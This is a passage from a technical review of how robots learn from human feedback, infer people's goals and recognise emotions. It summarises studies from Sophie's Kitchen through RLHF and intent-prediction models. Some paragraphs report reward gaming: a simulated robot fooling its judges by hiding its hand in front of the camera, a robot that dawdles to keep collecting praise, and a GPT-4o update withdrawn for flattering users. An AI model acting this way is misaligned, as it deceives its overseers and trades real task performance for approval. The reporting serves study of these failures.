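Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the human teacher. They scored each method on a scale from 0, no better than learning without a teacher, to 1, the maximum possible gain. With constant, perfect feedback, policy shaping scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while converting feedback into reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher commented half the time and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still did better on Frogger, but a method that used feedback to bias the choice of action did better on Pac-Man. The learner also knew the teacher's true reliability in advance, which a robot in a home would not.

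A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, pointed out that counting labels still turns them into numbers. But unlike rewards, these numbers do not add up over time, and this difference turned out to matter with real people.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and marked moves as correct or bad. On one board, programs that learned from the volunteers' labels averaged 462 points over 1,000 games, compared with 444 with a simulated teacher and 426 with no teacher. On a second board, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated teacher marked every move outside one winning strategy as wrong, while the volunteers accepted any sensible route to a win.

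The volunteers gave no feedback on about 30% of moves, so Cederborg and colleagues also tested how to interpret silence. When they told people that silence would count as approval for Pac-Man, the labels became about as useful as the simulated teacher's. Telling people that silence meant disapproval made little difference. However, all the volunteers judged recordings, so they could not adapt their teaching to a learner.

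### How people really give feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had already studied people teaching a live learner. They built a computer game in which a simulated robot called Sophie had to learn to bake a cake. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. Players could use the mouse to send any reward between −1 and 1, either about the situation in general or about a particular object. The instructions described these rewards as feedback. Eighteen people played, and each was paid $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie could bake alone afterwards.

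On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing nearly everything wrong. Some told the experimenters they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Players may also have concluded that blame had no effect, because Q-learning produces no visible reaction to a single punishment.

People also used praise to suggest what Sophie should do next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 players gave at least one reward for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. She hadn't yet done anything with it that could deserve praise, so the reward only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. Players also rewarded Sophie more often as training went on, apparently because they saw that it was working. Thomaz and colleagues had expected the opposite, based on earlier work.

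Treating these signals as ordinary reward leads to several kinds of error. For example, if the player praises the bowl just after Sophie turns towards the shelf, Q-learning assigns the reward to the turn, and she learns to repeat it.

Generous praise can instead teach a robot to avoid finishing its task. Suppose a teacher gives an average of 0.5 per step for trying, and 1 for finishing the cake, which ends the game. With the study's discount factor of 0.75, continuing forever without finishing is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.75) = 2, twice as much as finishing now. The vacuum robot that dumps dirt to clean it up again exploits its reward in the same way. To prevent this, as Cederborg and colleagues note, a teacher would have to punish each mistake by more than the sum of all the praise for correcting it, which requires keeping track of many rewards. Teachers also tend to stop praising once a task seems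 learned, and an algorithm that relies on steady rewards treats the missing praise as a loss.

Despite these misreadings, 17 of the 18 players succeeded in teaching Sophie, though the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* reports that the time it took depended greatly on the player's teaching strategy. TAMER and policy shaping both avoid the dawdling problem because neither adds up approval over time. But neither detects hints about the next action, so both would still credit a hint to the wrong action.

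Thomaz and Breazeal adapted the game to its players by adding a separate way to point Sophie to an object and by making her undo her last action, where possible, after a punishment. *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people* (Breazeal, 2009) reports that the modified program learned much more efficiently in later experiments.

### Showing the teacher what the robot has understood

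Players had to guess what Sophie was learning from her actions alone. Breazeal's group at MIT tried to make this easier by having the learner display its internal state. In an online version of the game, Sophie looked for a second at each object she might use before choosing one, so the more undecided she was, the longer she looked around. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, found that this improved the timing of people's hints. Among players who saw this behaviour, 48% of all hints came when Sophie had three or more equally good options, compared with 36% among players whose Sophie did not look around. The share that came when she had three or fewer was 79%, compared with 85%. (Hints given when she had exactly three count in both shares.)

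The group's robot Leonardo had more than 20 motors in its face. Its designers linked expressions to stages of learning. A brief look of surprise meant it was storing a new event as something to learn, and a look of concentration meant it was practising a known task. It leaned forward with a hand to its ear when its speech recognition failed.

Thomaz tested such cues with 21 people who taught Leonardo the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. For one group, the robot followed their pointing with its eyes, nodded, and shrugged when something went wrong. For the other, it moved only as the task required and answered direct questions. After exclusions, nine sessions remained in each group. Sessions averaged 105 seconds with the cues and 176 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

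The benefit was clearest in sessions with two or more errors, which averaged 112 seconds with the expressive robot and 293 seconds with the other. In sessions with at most one error, the expressive robot was no faster. When people wanted to label the blue button but noticed that Leonardo was still looking at the red one, they labelled the red one instead. The study was small, and Leonardo was learning names from speech and pointing, not a task from rewards. But the results suggest that some failures of teaching come from what the teacher cannot see, and that a better learning algorithm alone would not fix them.

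### "This attempt or that one?"

Rating each action also requires a consistent scale. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, so the same performance earns less praise later. Asking someone to choose between two attempts avoids this problem because the person judges both at once, by the same standard.

The usual formula for such choices dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it. It is noisy rationality with two options:

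$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{\exp(\beta V_A)}{\exp(\beta V_A) + \exp(\beta V_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta (V_A - V_B))}$$

V is the value of each attempt. With β = 1 and A worth 2 more than B, the person picks A 88% of the time. If B is worth 2 more than a third attempt, C, the formula predicts that the person will pick A over C 98% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. To learn a reward function, a program treats the value of each attempt as the sum of the rewards along it, then adjusts the reward weights to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible.

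Comparisons let people teach a robot they cannot operate. The resident in the corridor, for example, can say which of two trips by the delivery robot bothered her less. From her answers, the robot learns only how the trips differ in value to her. Adding 10 to the value of every trip would not change the probability of any answer, so the robot cannot tell whether she found both trips pleasant or both unbearable. Each answer also carries little information. Even if the person never errs, picking out one of 1,000 candidate reward functions takes at least ten questions, which is why some robots chose which questions to ask.

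By 2016 researchers had used comparisons mainly on small problems with hand-picked features, and sometimes with simulated people. In one of the more practical systems, from Cornell University in 2013, a robot proposed a movement for a grocery-checkout task and the user supplied one that only had to be slightly better, not perfect. The robot learned from the correction that the user preferred the new movement to its own.

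### Values from stories

All these methods need someone to do the teaching. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech looked for teaching material that already existed. In February 2016 they presented Quixote, a system that learns from stories, in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*. In WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, Harrison said that instilling values through demonstrations or critiques would take a great many of them, but that stories are "plentiful".

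Quixote built on Scheherazade, Riedl's earlier system for generating stories. Scheherazade collected short accounts of a familiar situation, written in simple sentences by people online. It grouped sentences that describe the same event and worked out which events usually come before others. This produced a plot graph, a map of the acceptable ways the situation can unfold, which Quixote converted into a reward signal. According to Innovation Toronto's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, the program was rewarded for acting like a story's protagonist, but not for acting randomly or like the antagonist. It practised over many thousands of simulated runs.

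The test was an errand to fetch medicine from a simulated pharmacy. If a program is rewarded only for getting the medicine home quickly, stealing it earns the most reward, because queuing and paying take extra steps. The story-based reward gave points for queuing and paying, and the program learned to get the medicine in the accepted way.

This solves one part of the problem, since nobody had to write a rule against theft or even think of it. But the program learned how people usually run one kind of errand, which is closer to a social convention than to what the field calls a value. Its reward came from matching events in the graph and did not reflect why people pay, such as the harm theft does to the pharmacist. If another customer collapsed in the queue and no contributor had written about that, the program would earn no reward for helping. It also could not learn what matters to a particular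 owner, as a robot might from watching a household.

The stories also had to be simple. Riedl told WABE that they had clear lessons and right and wrong answers, and that AI could not yet truly understand novels and films. Language models have since made hand-built plot graphs largely unnecessary, because they learn such conventions from vast amounts of ordinary text.

### Comparisons after 2016

Comparisons had by far the most influence of these methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. The network learned a reward function that explained their choices, and a reinforcement learning program trained on that reward while people judged new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, a task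 whose reward is hard to write by hand, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of someone's time.

In the same project, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera instead. The people judging the clips rewarded this because it looked like grasping.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same procedure to language models. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. RLHF became a standard way to turn a program that continues text into a usable assistant. TAMER had a smaller following. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended it to tasks with high-dimensional inputs, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used trainers' facial expressions as the reward.

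By 2025, RLHF was used alongside rewards that a computer can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly on problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code. For helpfulness and harmlessness, which have no such answers, it used learned models of human preference. The formula for modeling people's choices has changed little, although it doesn't account for their systematic biases.

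Flattery is one of the best-documented results of such biases. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it agreed with users too readily and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers over good ones.

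## Inferring intent from movement and acting on it

A teacher's feedback comes after an action, but a robot working beside someone often has to respond while that person is still moving. When the man at breakfast reaches towards two cups, the robot has little more than a second to work out which one he wants and bring the coffee pot to the right side of the table.

### From a path to a goal

Inverse planning infers a goal by asking which one would make the observed actions sensible. It uses the same reasoning as inverse reinforcement learning to answer a narrower question. IRL estimates what matters to a person over many tasks, while inverse planning usually takes the cost of moving as known and looks for the purpose of this one movement. The robot goes through three steps:

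1. List the possible goals and give each a starting probability.
2. For each goal, work out how efficient the movement so far would be if that were the goal.
3. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeat as the movement continues.

Suppose the two cups each lie 10 units from the man's hand. After his hand has travelled 4 units, cup A is 6.5 units away and cup B is 8.5. If he wants A, his whole reach will be at least 10.5 units long, a detour of 0.5. If he wants B, it will be at least 12.5 units, a detour of 2.5. With noisy rationality, and a simplification that looks only at the start, the current position and the distance covered, the update is

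$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(\text{goal}) \times \exp(-\beta \times \text{detour})$$

If both cups start out equally likely, the same reach gives a 60% chance that he wants A at β = 0.2, 88% at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 5. The robot's confidence therefore depends heavily on how directly it assumes people move. It also depends on the starting probabilities. If the man uses cup B on four mornings out of five, the same reach gives A a 65% chance at β = 1 but only 27% at β = 0.2, where B remains more likely.

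### How closely this matches people's own guesses

People make such guesses all the time, and *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether inverse planning describes how they do it. Sixteen people watched 99 animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, seen from above. The instructions described each dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and the viewer rated how likely each goal was.

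Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. In the simplest, the dot has one fixed goal. In the second, it occasionally changes its goal. In the third, it may visit another place on the way to its final goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb that ignores the dot's history and favours whatever it has just moved towards.

Two more experiments used similar mazes. In one, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which route the same alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

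| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Goal with a stop on the way | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the goal during the movement | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judging an earlier goal in hindsight | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predicting a route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The correlation of 0.97 was only slightly higher than the 0.96 that the rule of thumb reached in the same experiment. Most of the dots headed fairly directly for one place, and every method gives much the same answer for such paths. The methods differ when earlier moves matter. In some animations the dot went around a wall that had a gap, then reached a point where its latest moves fit A and B equally well as goals. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot that wanted B would have gone through the gap. The inverse planning models reproduced this judgment, while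 the rule of thumb gave A and B about equal probability.

No single model performed best in every experiment, so people seem to consider different kinds of goals in different situations. The best value of β also varied. For the changing-goal model, it was 2 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, where participants read that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. A robot designer therefore could not use one value of β from these experiments in every situation.

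The mazes were also much simpler than a kitchen. Viewers knew all the possible goals in the first two experiments, and the models assumed that the dot knew the whole maze. The results show that inverse planning predicts what a human onlooker would conclude, which is useful for a robot that people expect to understand them. But the results do not show how often the onlooker or the robot would be right about a real person.

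### Helping before the goal is certain

In shared autonomy, a robot combines a person's commands with its own assistance. Many people who use robotic arms because of a disability steer them with a joystick that controls only two directions at a time. To position a fork, they must keep switching between modes, for example from moving the robot's hand to turning it. A robot that could infer what they were reaching for could do much of this work for them.

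By 2015, the usual method was to predict the person's goal and then help. In a well-known version that Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa published in 2013, the robot picks the most likely goal and blends the person's command with its own plan, giving its plan more weight as its confidence grows. In the experiments, confidence was zero beyond a set distance from the nearest target and rose steadily to 1 at the target. The person therefore got no help early on, and on a crowded table the robot might not single out one object until the hand had almost reached it.

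*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) treats the person's goal as the hidden state of a POMDP. The robot uses a form of the maximum-entropy method to maintain a probability for each goal, then chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost across all of them. It can often help without knowing the goal, because some movements are useful for several goals.

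Suppose the robot's hand is far from two cups, A and B, that lie 40 degrees apart, and the robot gives A a 60% probability of being the goal and B 40%. Moving one unit straight towards A brings the hand 1 unit closer to A and about 0.77 units closer to B, or 0.91 units closer to the goal on average. Moving one unit in the direction halfway between the cups brings it about 0.94 units closer to both. The second movement is therefore better on average, even though A is the more likely goal.

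Since exact planning was impractical here too, Javdani and colleagues used an approximation called hindsight optimization, or QMDP, which assumes that the robot will learn the true goal immediately after its next movement. The robot then only has to solve the problem separately for each goal and average the results:

$$Q(b, a, u) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, a, u)$$

Here *b*(*g*) is the probability of goal *g*, *x* is the robot's position and *u* is the person's command. *Q<sub>g</sub>* is the total future cost of taking action *a* now if *g* is the goal. In the experiment, the robot calculated these costs as though it would finish the task alone.

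A robot using this approximation never moves just to find out what the person wants, because the approximation assumes that this will soon be known. That would be a serious flaw in many settings, but here the person keeps providing new evidence by moving the joystick. Javdani and colleagues also expected people to be frustrated by a robot that steered them into situations that would reveal their intent.

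The robot updated its probabilities about what the person wanted using only their joystick commands. If it thought the person wanted cup A, it moved the hand towards A. Had it then treated that movement as a sign of what the person wanted, it would have become more confident in A because of its own action.

Ten people with robotics experience tried both methods, half starting with each. They used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup, picking up each object once with each method. With the POMDP method, they were faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

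Javdani and colleagues had expected people to prefer the faster POMDP method, but opinions were divided and leaned towards blending. When asked whether they would like to use each system, people gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the POMDP method 4.1. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the POMDP method), the average was 2.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, as one would expect with ten people. People did feel significantly more in control with blending (p = 0.007). One participant recognised that the POMDP method was faster but disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

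The recorded movements help explain the split. Some people who preferred the POMDP method let the robot do most of the moving and corrected it only to indicate which object they wanted. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements. The robot had a rough estimate of their goal but not of the route they preferred, and their pushing suggests that it was following one they would not have chosen.

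The study left open whether people would accept less control when the task was harder. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* with 23 able-bodied people who used a robot arm to spear pieces of food. Blending provided help only 31% of the time, and the hard part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start. People again felt less in control with the POMDP method, but this time they liked it more than blending and ranked it higher.

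A fully automatic version was faster still, but it chose the food itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". People seem willing to give up some control over the movement when the task is difficult, but much less willing to let the robot choose the goal.

### How early a robot can tell

In a factory, the person and the robot usually move separately, and the robot has to avoid reaching into the same bin as the person. In *Fast Target Prediction of Human Reaching Motion for Cooperative Human-Robot Manipulation Tasks*, Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah (2015) predicted where a hand was going without assuming that people move efficiently. They recorded a person reaching repeatedly from three starting positions for each of four objects in a row, 25 to 30 cm apart. For each of the 12 combinations, the program learned the hand's average position at each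 moment and how much it varied. It then used Bayes' rule to find which of the 12 patterns best matched a new reach as it unfolded.

The table shows how often this method picked the right one of the 12, after seven recorded examples of each. The second row gives the results for Gaussian mixtures, a standard method that Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah ran on the same data.

| Share of the reach seen | 20% | 43% | 60% | 80% |
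|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah's method | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Gaussian mixtures | 57% | 86% | 97% | 99% |

The method was better in the first part of the reach and slightly worse by the end. The early advantage matters more, because a robot gains little from a correct prediction once the hand has nearly arrived. When the method was wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring object.

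The program could also use knowledge of the task, such as which part normally comes next, to set the starting probability of each reach. In simulations, this helped when the guess about the next step was right more than 30% of the time. Guesses that were right 10% or 20% of the time were better than random guessing, which would have been right 8% of the time, but they made the predictions worse because the program gave them too much weight.

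They also ran the system live with a PR2 robot, which watched the first 0.42 seconds of each reach and then went to a different bin from the one it predicted the person would use. It predicted correctly in 80% of 20 trials with the objects in a row and 70% of 20 trials with them in a grid. A later report, *Fast Motion Prediction for Collaborative Robotics* (Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah, 2016), gives 70% accuracy after 0.4 seconds. This is fast enough to be useful, but about one in every three to five predictions was wrong, so the robot would still need a way to avoid collisions. The 2015 system had learned from the same person it was tested on, using motion-capture equipment that few homes or factories have.

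A person's gaze provides evidence of intent before the hand moves. In a 2016 experiment, a robot predicted a request from its user's gaze and began to act before the user finished making the request. The robot completed the task 2.5 seconds faster on average than a version that waited.

Household activities unfold over longer periods, and the objects involved provide much of the evidence about what a person is doing. A program described in *Learning Human Activities and Object Affordances from RGB-D Videos* (2012) learned from depth-camera recordings to label objects by their affordances, meaning what a person can do with them. The labels included movable, pourable and drinkable. A robot used the program to recognise what someone was doing and carry out a preprogrammed response.

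*Anticipating Human Activities using Object Affordances for Reactive Robotic Response* (Koppula and Saxena, 2013) extended this approach to activities that had not begun yet. If someone is reaching for a cup, the program uses what people do with cups to predict possible next actions and where they would take the hand. It tracks many possible futures, each with a probability based on how well the person's movements, the objects and their affordances fit together. In tests on people who were not in the training data, the next activity was among its top three predictions 75% of the time one second ahead, 69% at three seconds and 58% at ten. The journal version (Koppula and Saxena, 2016) raised these figures to 84%, 74% and 62%.

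Predicting correctly more than half the time, ten seconds ahead, is a considerable achievement, but the scoring rule is generous because it allows three predictions. A robot deciding whether to pour milk or clear the table has to act on one. Three predictions could still be useful if one response suits them all, as in shared autonomy.

### When the person is mistaken about the scene

All these methods can go wrong when the person has a false belief. Suppose the robot moves the sugar bowl to a shelf while the man is out of the room. He comes back and reaches for its old place on the table, where the salt is now the nearest object. A robot that assumes he knows where everything is will probably conclude that he wants salt.

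*Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (Devin, Milliez and colleagues, 2016) described a system that avoids this error by tracking what each person believes. The robot turns its sensor data into a list of simple facts, such as that a mug is full or next to a bottle. It keeps a separate list for each person and updates it only with changes that person could have perceived, so the man's list still has the sugar bowl on the table.

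The system then applies inverse planning to this list instead of to the real room. For each possible intention, a Markov decision process gives the action a rational person would take to carry it out. With the man's list as the current state, reaching for the old place makes sense if he wants sugar. The robot also tracks whether its partners know the current plan and which steps are finished. It speaks up if a false belief is likely to disrupt the task, for instance if someone does not realise it is their turn.

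Devin and colleagues present a design rather than an experiment, and acknowledge that robots were still far from fluid joint action with people. The method also depends on the robot's estimate of what someone could perceive. The man's list would be wrong if he had faced the shelf without noticing the bowl, or if his daughter had told him about it over the phone.

### The goal that is not on the list

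Every method so far chooses among goals or activities that someone listed or labelled in advance. The most common cause of failure is that people often want something else.

Suppose the man is reaching for the sugar bowl, which is 10 units from where his hand started and directly in its path. After his hand has moved 4 units, the detour for the bowl is zero. If the bowl is on the robot's list, then at β = 1 the robot gives it a 59% chance of being the goal and cup A a 36% chance. If only the cups are on the list, the robot gives cup A the same 88% as before. As the hand continues straight toward the bowl, the probability the robot wrongly gives cup A rises, reaching 99.6% when the man picks up the sugar.

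By that point, neither cup explains the movement well. The detours are about 4 units for A and 9.5 for B, and someone who wanted a cup is unlikely to have gone so far out of the way. But Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the list, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one discards the evidence that all of them fit badly. More observation does not fix this, and a higher β makes it worse.

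A similar problem arose in the feeding study. The robot's camera sometimes located food slightly wrongly, so the position the person wanted was not among the robot's targets. When people tried to correct the fork, the robot kept moving it back to the wrong place. Javdani and colleagues suggested that the robot should detect such conflicts and help less. This requires measuring how well even the best-fitting goal explains the person's actions, which the basic method does not do.

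A system can also miss a person's goal because the goal changes. The shared-autonomy systems assumed that the person kept one goal throughout, which is reasonable for picking up a cup but less so for making breakfast. In the first maze experiment, the model that made this assumption fitted people's judgments worst.

In *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2023), Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis found that Bayesian inference and Markov decision processes were still common, alongside neural networks that map observations directly to intentions. Most systems still worked only in a limited domain, simplified people's intentions unrealistically and predicted only the near future.

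### Video-language models in 2026

Models trained on large amounts of video and text can do without a fixed list of goals, because they can describe a goal in words. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The first processes a video and proposes possible intentions, such as making coffee or heating water for tea. The second picks, from up to five of these, the one that best explains the person's actions. This resembles inverse planning, except that the model generates the list itself and evaluates the fit using its training instead of calculating detours.

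They tested the second step on IntentQA, a set of questions about people's intentions in short videos, each with five possible answers. Their system chose the right answer 85% of the time, compared with 78% for people and 58% for the best earlier system they compared. A language model without access to the videos had scored 52%, far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the wording of the questions and answers provides substantial clues to the right answers.

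The system did much worse when it had to come up with the answers itself, as a robot in a kitchen must. Its answers scored 19 out of 100 for the words they shared with the correct ones, while an untrained version of Qwen3-VL that answered the question directly scored 20. These scores understate both systems, because a correct answer in different words counts as a poor match. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the two-step system scored 35 and the untrained model scored 41, so proposing a list first did not clearly help.

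Rahimi and colleagues used recorded clips, and the system did not have to predict a reach in its first half-second or decide how to help. They warn that continuously monitoring people's intentions may feel like surveillance, and that the model may work less well for groups who rarely appear in its training videos.

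## Recognising emotion from face, voice, body and physiology

Inferring a goal doesn't help the robot if the man at breakfast pushed his plate away because he slept badly. The robot needs to recognise his mood and keep out of his way. By 2016 researchers had built dozens of systems meant to give robots this ability. *A Survey of Autonomous Human Affect Detection Methods for Social Robots* (McColl, Hong and colleagues, 2015) reviewed them. Most of the systems follow the same steps. A sensor records the person, and a program measures features of the recording, such as the position of the eyebrows or the pitch of the voice. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, infers an emotion from these features, and the robot then chooses a response.

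### Categories and scales

A classifier can only choose from the emotions its designers list. The most common list was the psychologist Paul Ekman's: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Robohub's *Robots grow up* (2016) describes Ekman's fieldwork in Papua New Guinea, where villagers with no contact with other cultures could match photographs of these expressions to fitting situations, such as a sad face to the death of a loved one. Ekman also helped develop the Facial Action Coding System, which describes any expression as a combination of small movements, such as raising the inner eyebrows. Many robots detected these movements first and then inferred the emotion from them.

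Categories are convenient because a designer can write a response for each one. But Ekman's list has no correct label for a man who is bored, embarrassed or tired, so a robot that uses it will probably classify him as sad. Similarly, a robot whose only possible goals for him involve cups will classify a reach for the sugar as a reach for a cup. Many systems used lists even shorter than Ekman's, with three to five emotions.

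The main alternative was to rate affect on scales. Valence is how pleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated the person is. The tired man has slightly negative valence and low arousal, and the robot doesn't need a word for his state. The two scales don't distinguish between emotions with similar ratings. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly activated, but the robot should probably give an angry man some space and stay near a frightened one. Some psychologists added a third scale for how much in control the person feels, which separates anger from fear. Most robots that used scales had only valence and arousal, often with just two or three levels each.

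### What the sensors could pick up

Most robots used a single ordinary camera to read facial expressions. The program found the face, located the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and measured their shapes and positions or the texture of the skin around them. A common classifier was the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin. These programs usually worked well only when the person looked straight at the camera.

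The usual sensor for body language was Microsoft's Kinect, a depth-sensing games accessory. A robot called Brian 2.1 used one at lunch with eight care-home residents aged 83 to 92. The best classifiers got the residents' arousal right 94% of the time and their valence 78%, using features such as how far they leaned and how fast they moved. Arousal was probably easier because people tend to move faster when they are more activated.

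Programs that recognised emotion from the voice measured pitch, loudness, speaking rate and the strength of different frequencies. Their accuracy depended heavily on how many emotions they had to tell apart. One program distinguished anger from a neutral voice 97% of the time, but scored only 59% once happiness, boredom and sadness were added. Ordinary conversation was harder still. When 22 older adults talked to a small humanoid robot called Nao about their health and well-being, the best features told positive from negative speech correctly only 50% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

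Physiological signals include heart rate, the electrical conductance of the skin (which rises with sweating) and muscle tension. No single signal identifies an emotion. The heart can slow in both sadness and disgust, for instance, but skin conductance tends to fall in sadness and rise in disgust. In one experiment, 36 people wore sensors while they watched a robot arm reach for things at different speeds, then rated their own arousal and valence. A program used the signals to classify each as low, medium or high. It was right 74% of the time for arousal and 70% for valence on the data it had learned from, but only 61% and 62% on new data. That is well above the 33% expected from guessing, and the reactions were real. The drawback is that few people want to wear electrodes in daily life.

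### Combining channels

A robot that uses several channels can still recognise emotion from a person's voice when their face is turned away. Combining channels may also correct errors in one of them, provided the others don't have the same errors.

Alonso-Martín, Malfaz and colleagues (2013), in *A Multimodal Emotion Detection System during Human-Robot Interaction*, combined two voice classifiers with two existing face programs on Maggie, a doll-like robot, to distinguish happiness, sadness, surprise and a neutral state. The face programs became unreliable while people were talking, so the system relied on the voice during speech and on the face during silence, and combined the results once the person finished speaking.

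To combine them, it needed to know how far to trust each answer. Alonso-Martín and colleagues first measured how often each classifier gave each answer for each true emotion. If M<sub>ij</sub> is the share of cases of emotion *i* that a classifier labels as *j*, and all the emotions are equally common, then the chance that the label is right is

$$P(\text{emotion } j \mid \text{label } j) = \frac{M_{jj}}{\sum_k M_{kj}}$$

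One of the voice classifiers labelled 80% of neutral voices as neutral, but it gave the same label to 50% of happy voices, 33% of sad ones and 43% of surprised ones. Its "neutral" labels were therefore correct only 80 / (80 + 50 + 33 + 43) = 39% of the time.

The system accepted whichever classifier output had the highest chance of being right. In an example from Alonso-Martín and colleagues, the person is sad, but three of the four classifiers output "neutral", with chances of 39%, 40% and 67%. The fourth, one of the two voice classifiers, outputs "sad" with a chance of more than 80%, so the system correctly chooses sadness.

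This rule ignores that the other three agree. If the four classifiers make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule combines their answers by multiplying the probabilities of all four, which on the same figures makes neutral the more likely state, at 59% to 41%. But the two face programs analyse the same face and probably share some mistakes, so multiplying would probably give their agreement too much weight. The best way to combine channels depends on how their errors are related, which the separate tests did not measure.

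The combined system was 83% accurate, compared with 56% to 76% for the individual classifiers, but that figure comes from a simulation of 10,000 cases that drew each classifier's answers at random according to its measured error rates. When 16 people then expressed emotions to Maggie on request, the accuracy was 77%. This is weak evidence that combining channels helped, because the better face program had scored 76% on its own in earlier tests with different people. If each of the 16 people showed each emotion once, the difference is about one display in 64.

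### From posed expressions to real ones

McColl and colleagues found that researchers had tested most face, voice and body-language systems on acted displays, which people pose on request, rather than on spontaneous ones. Physiological systems were the main exception.

Researchers often use posed emotions because they are easy to label and spontaneous ones are hard to collect. Alonso-Martín and colleagues first drove a robot around a research centre in Lisbon and let it approach people. The ten people who interacted with it showed almost only happiness or a neutral state. The team then asked 40 students to fake all four emotions. When a student's performance was restrained, even the human supervisor had trouble recognising the emotion.

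The Lisbon trial suggests that a classifier that does well on posed tests can still be wrong most of the times it detects a rare emotion. The classifier that correctly answered "sad" in the example above recognised 78% of sad voices and mislabelled 13% of neutral ones as sad. In a test with equal numbers of each emotion, it is usually right when it labels a voice sad. But if the man at breakfast sounded sad 5% of the time and neutral otherwise, then out of 1,000 remarks it would correctly label 39 of the 50 sad ones and mislabel about 120 of the 950 neutral ones as sad. He would not be sad about three out of four times that the robot tried to comfort him.

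Accuracy also fell when programs moved from databases to new people in front of a robot. Rabie and Handmann (2011), in *Fusion of Audio- and Visual Cues for Real-Life Emotional Human Robot Interaction*, tested a system on a database of acted displays and then with four live subjects:

| | Database, seven emotions | Live subjects, five emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Face and voice | 78% | 58% |
| Face only | 74% | 55% |
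| Voice only | 62% | 24% |
| Guessing | 14% | 20% |

In the live test, the voice classifier was hardly better than guessing, even though it had fewer emotions to choose from. The drop probably reflects new faces and voices and worse recording conditions. It doesn't come from the difference between acted and spontaneous emotion, because the live subjects were also posing on request. Spontaneous emotions might have lowered the scores further. The test had only four subjects, too few to estimate how large the drop would typically be.

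Tests of a robot called RobotVie showed a similar gap. Its program scored 93% and 97% on two databases of facial expressions. Fourteen people then moved and changed their expressions freely in front of the robot, and four observers later rated how happy they looked in each frame of the video. On new images of these people, the correlation between the program's output and the observers' ratings was 0.30, so the output explained about 9% of the variation in the ratings.

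By 2016, deep learning was starting to replace hand-designed features with ones that many-layered neural networks learn directly from images and sound. In that year's Emotion Recognition in the Wild challenge (EmotiW), programs sorted short clips, mostly from films, into Ekman's six emotions and neutral. The organisers' program scored about 40%. The winners, Fan and colleagues at the Chinese video company iQIYI, reached 59% by combining networks that analysed the face over time with a classifier for the sound.

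This was a large improvement on difficult material, with poor lighting and people who turned away from the camera, but the best program still got two clips in five wrong. The people in films are also acting, though in a scene rather than on an experimenter's instruction. Film-makers want the audience to recognise what a character feels, whereas someone eating breakfast alone isn't trying to show their feelings to anyone.

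### What robots did with the answer

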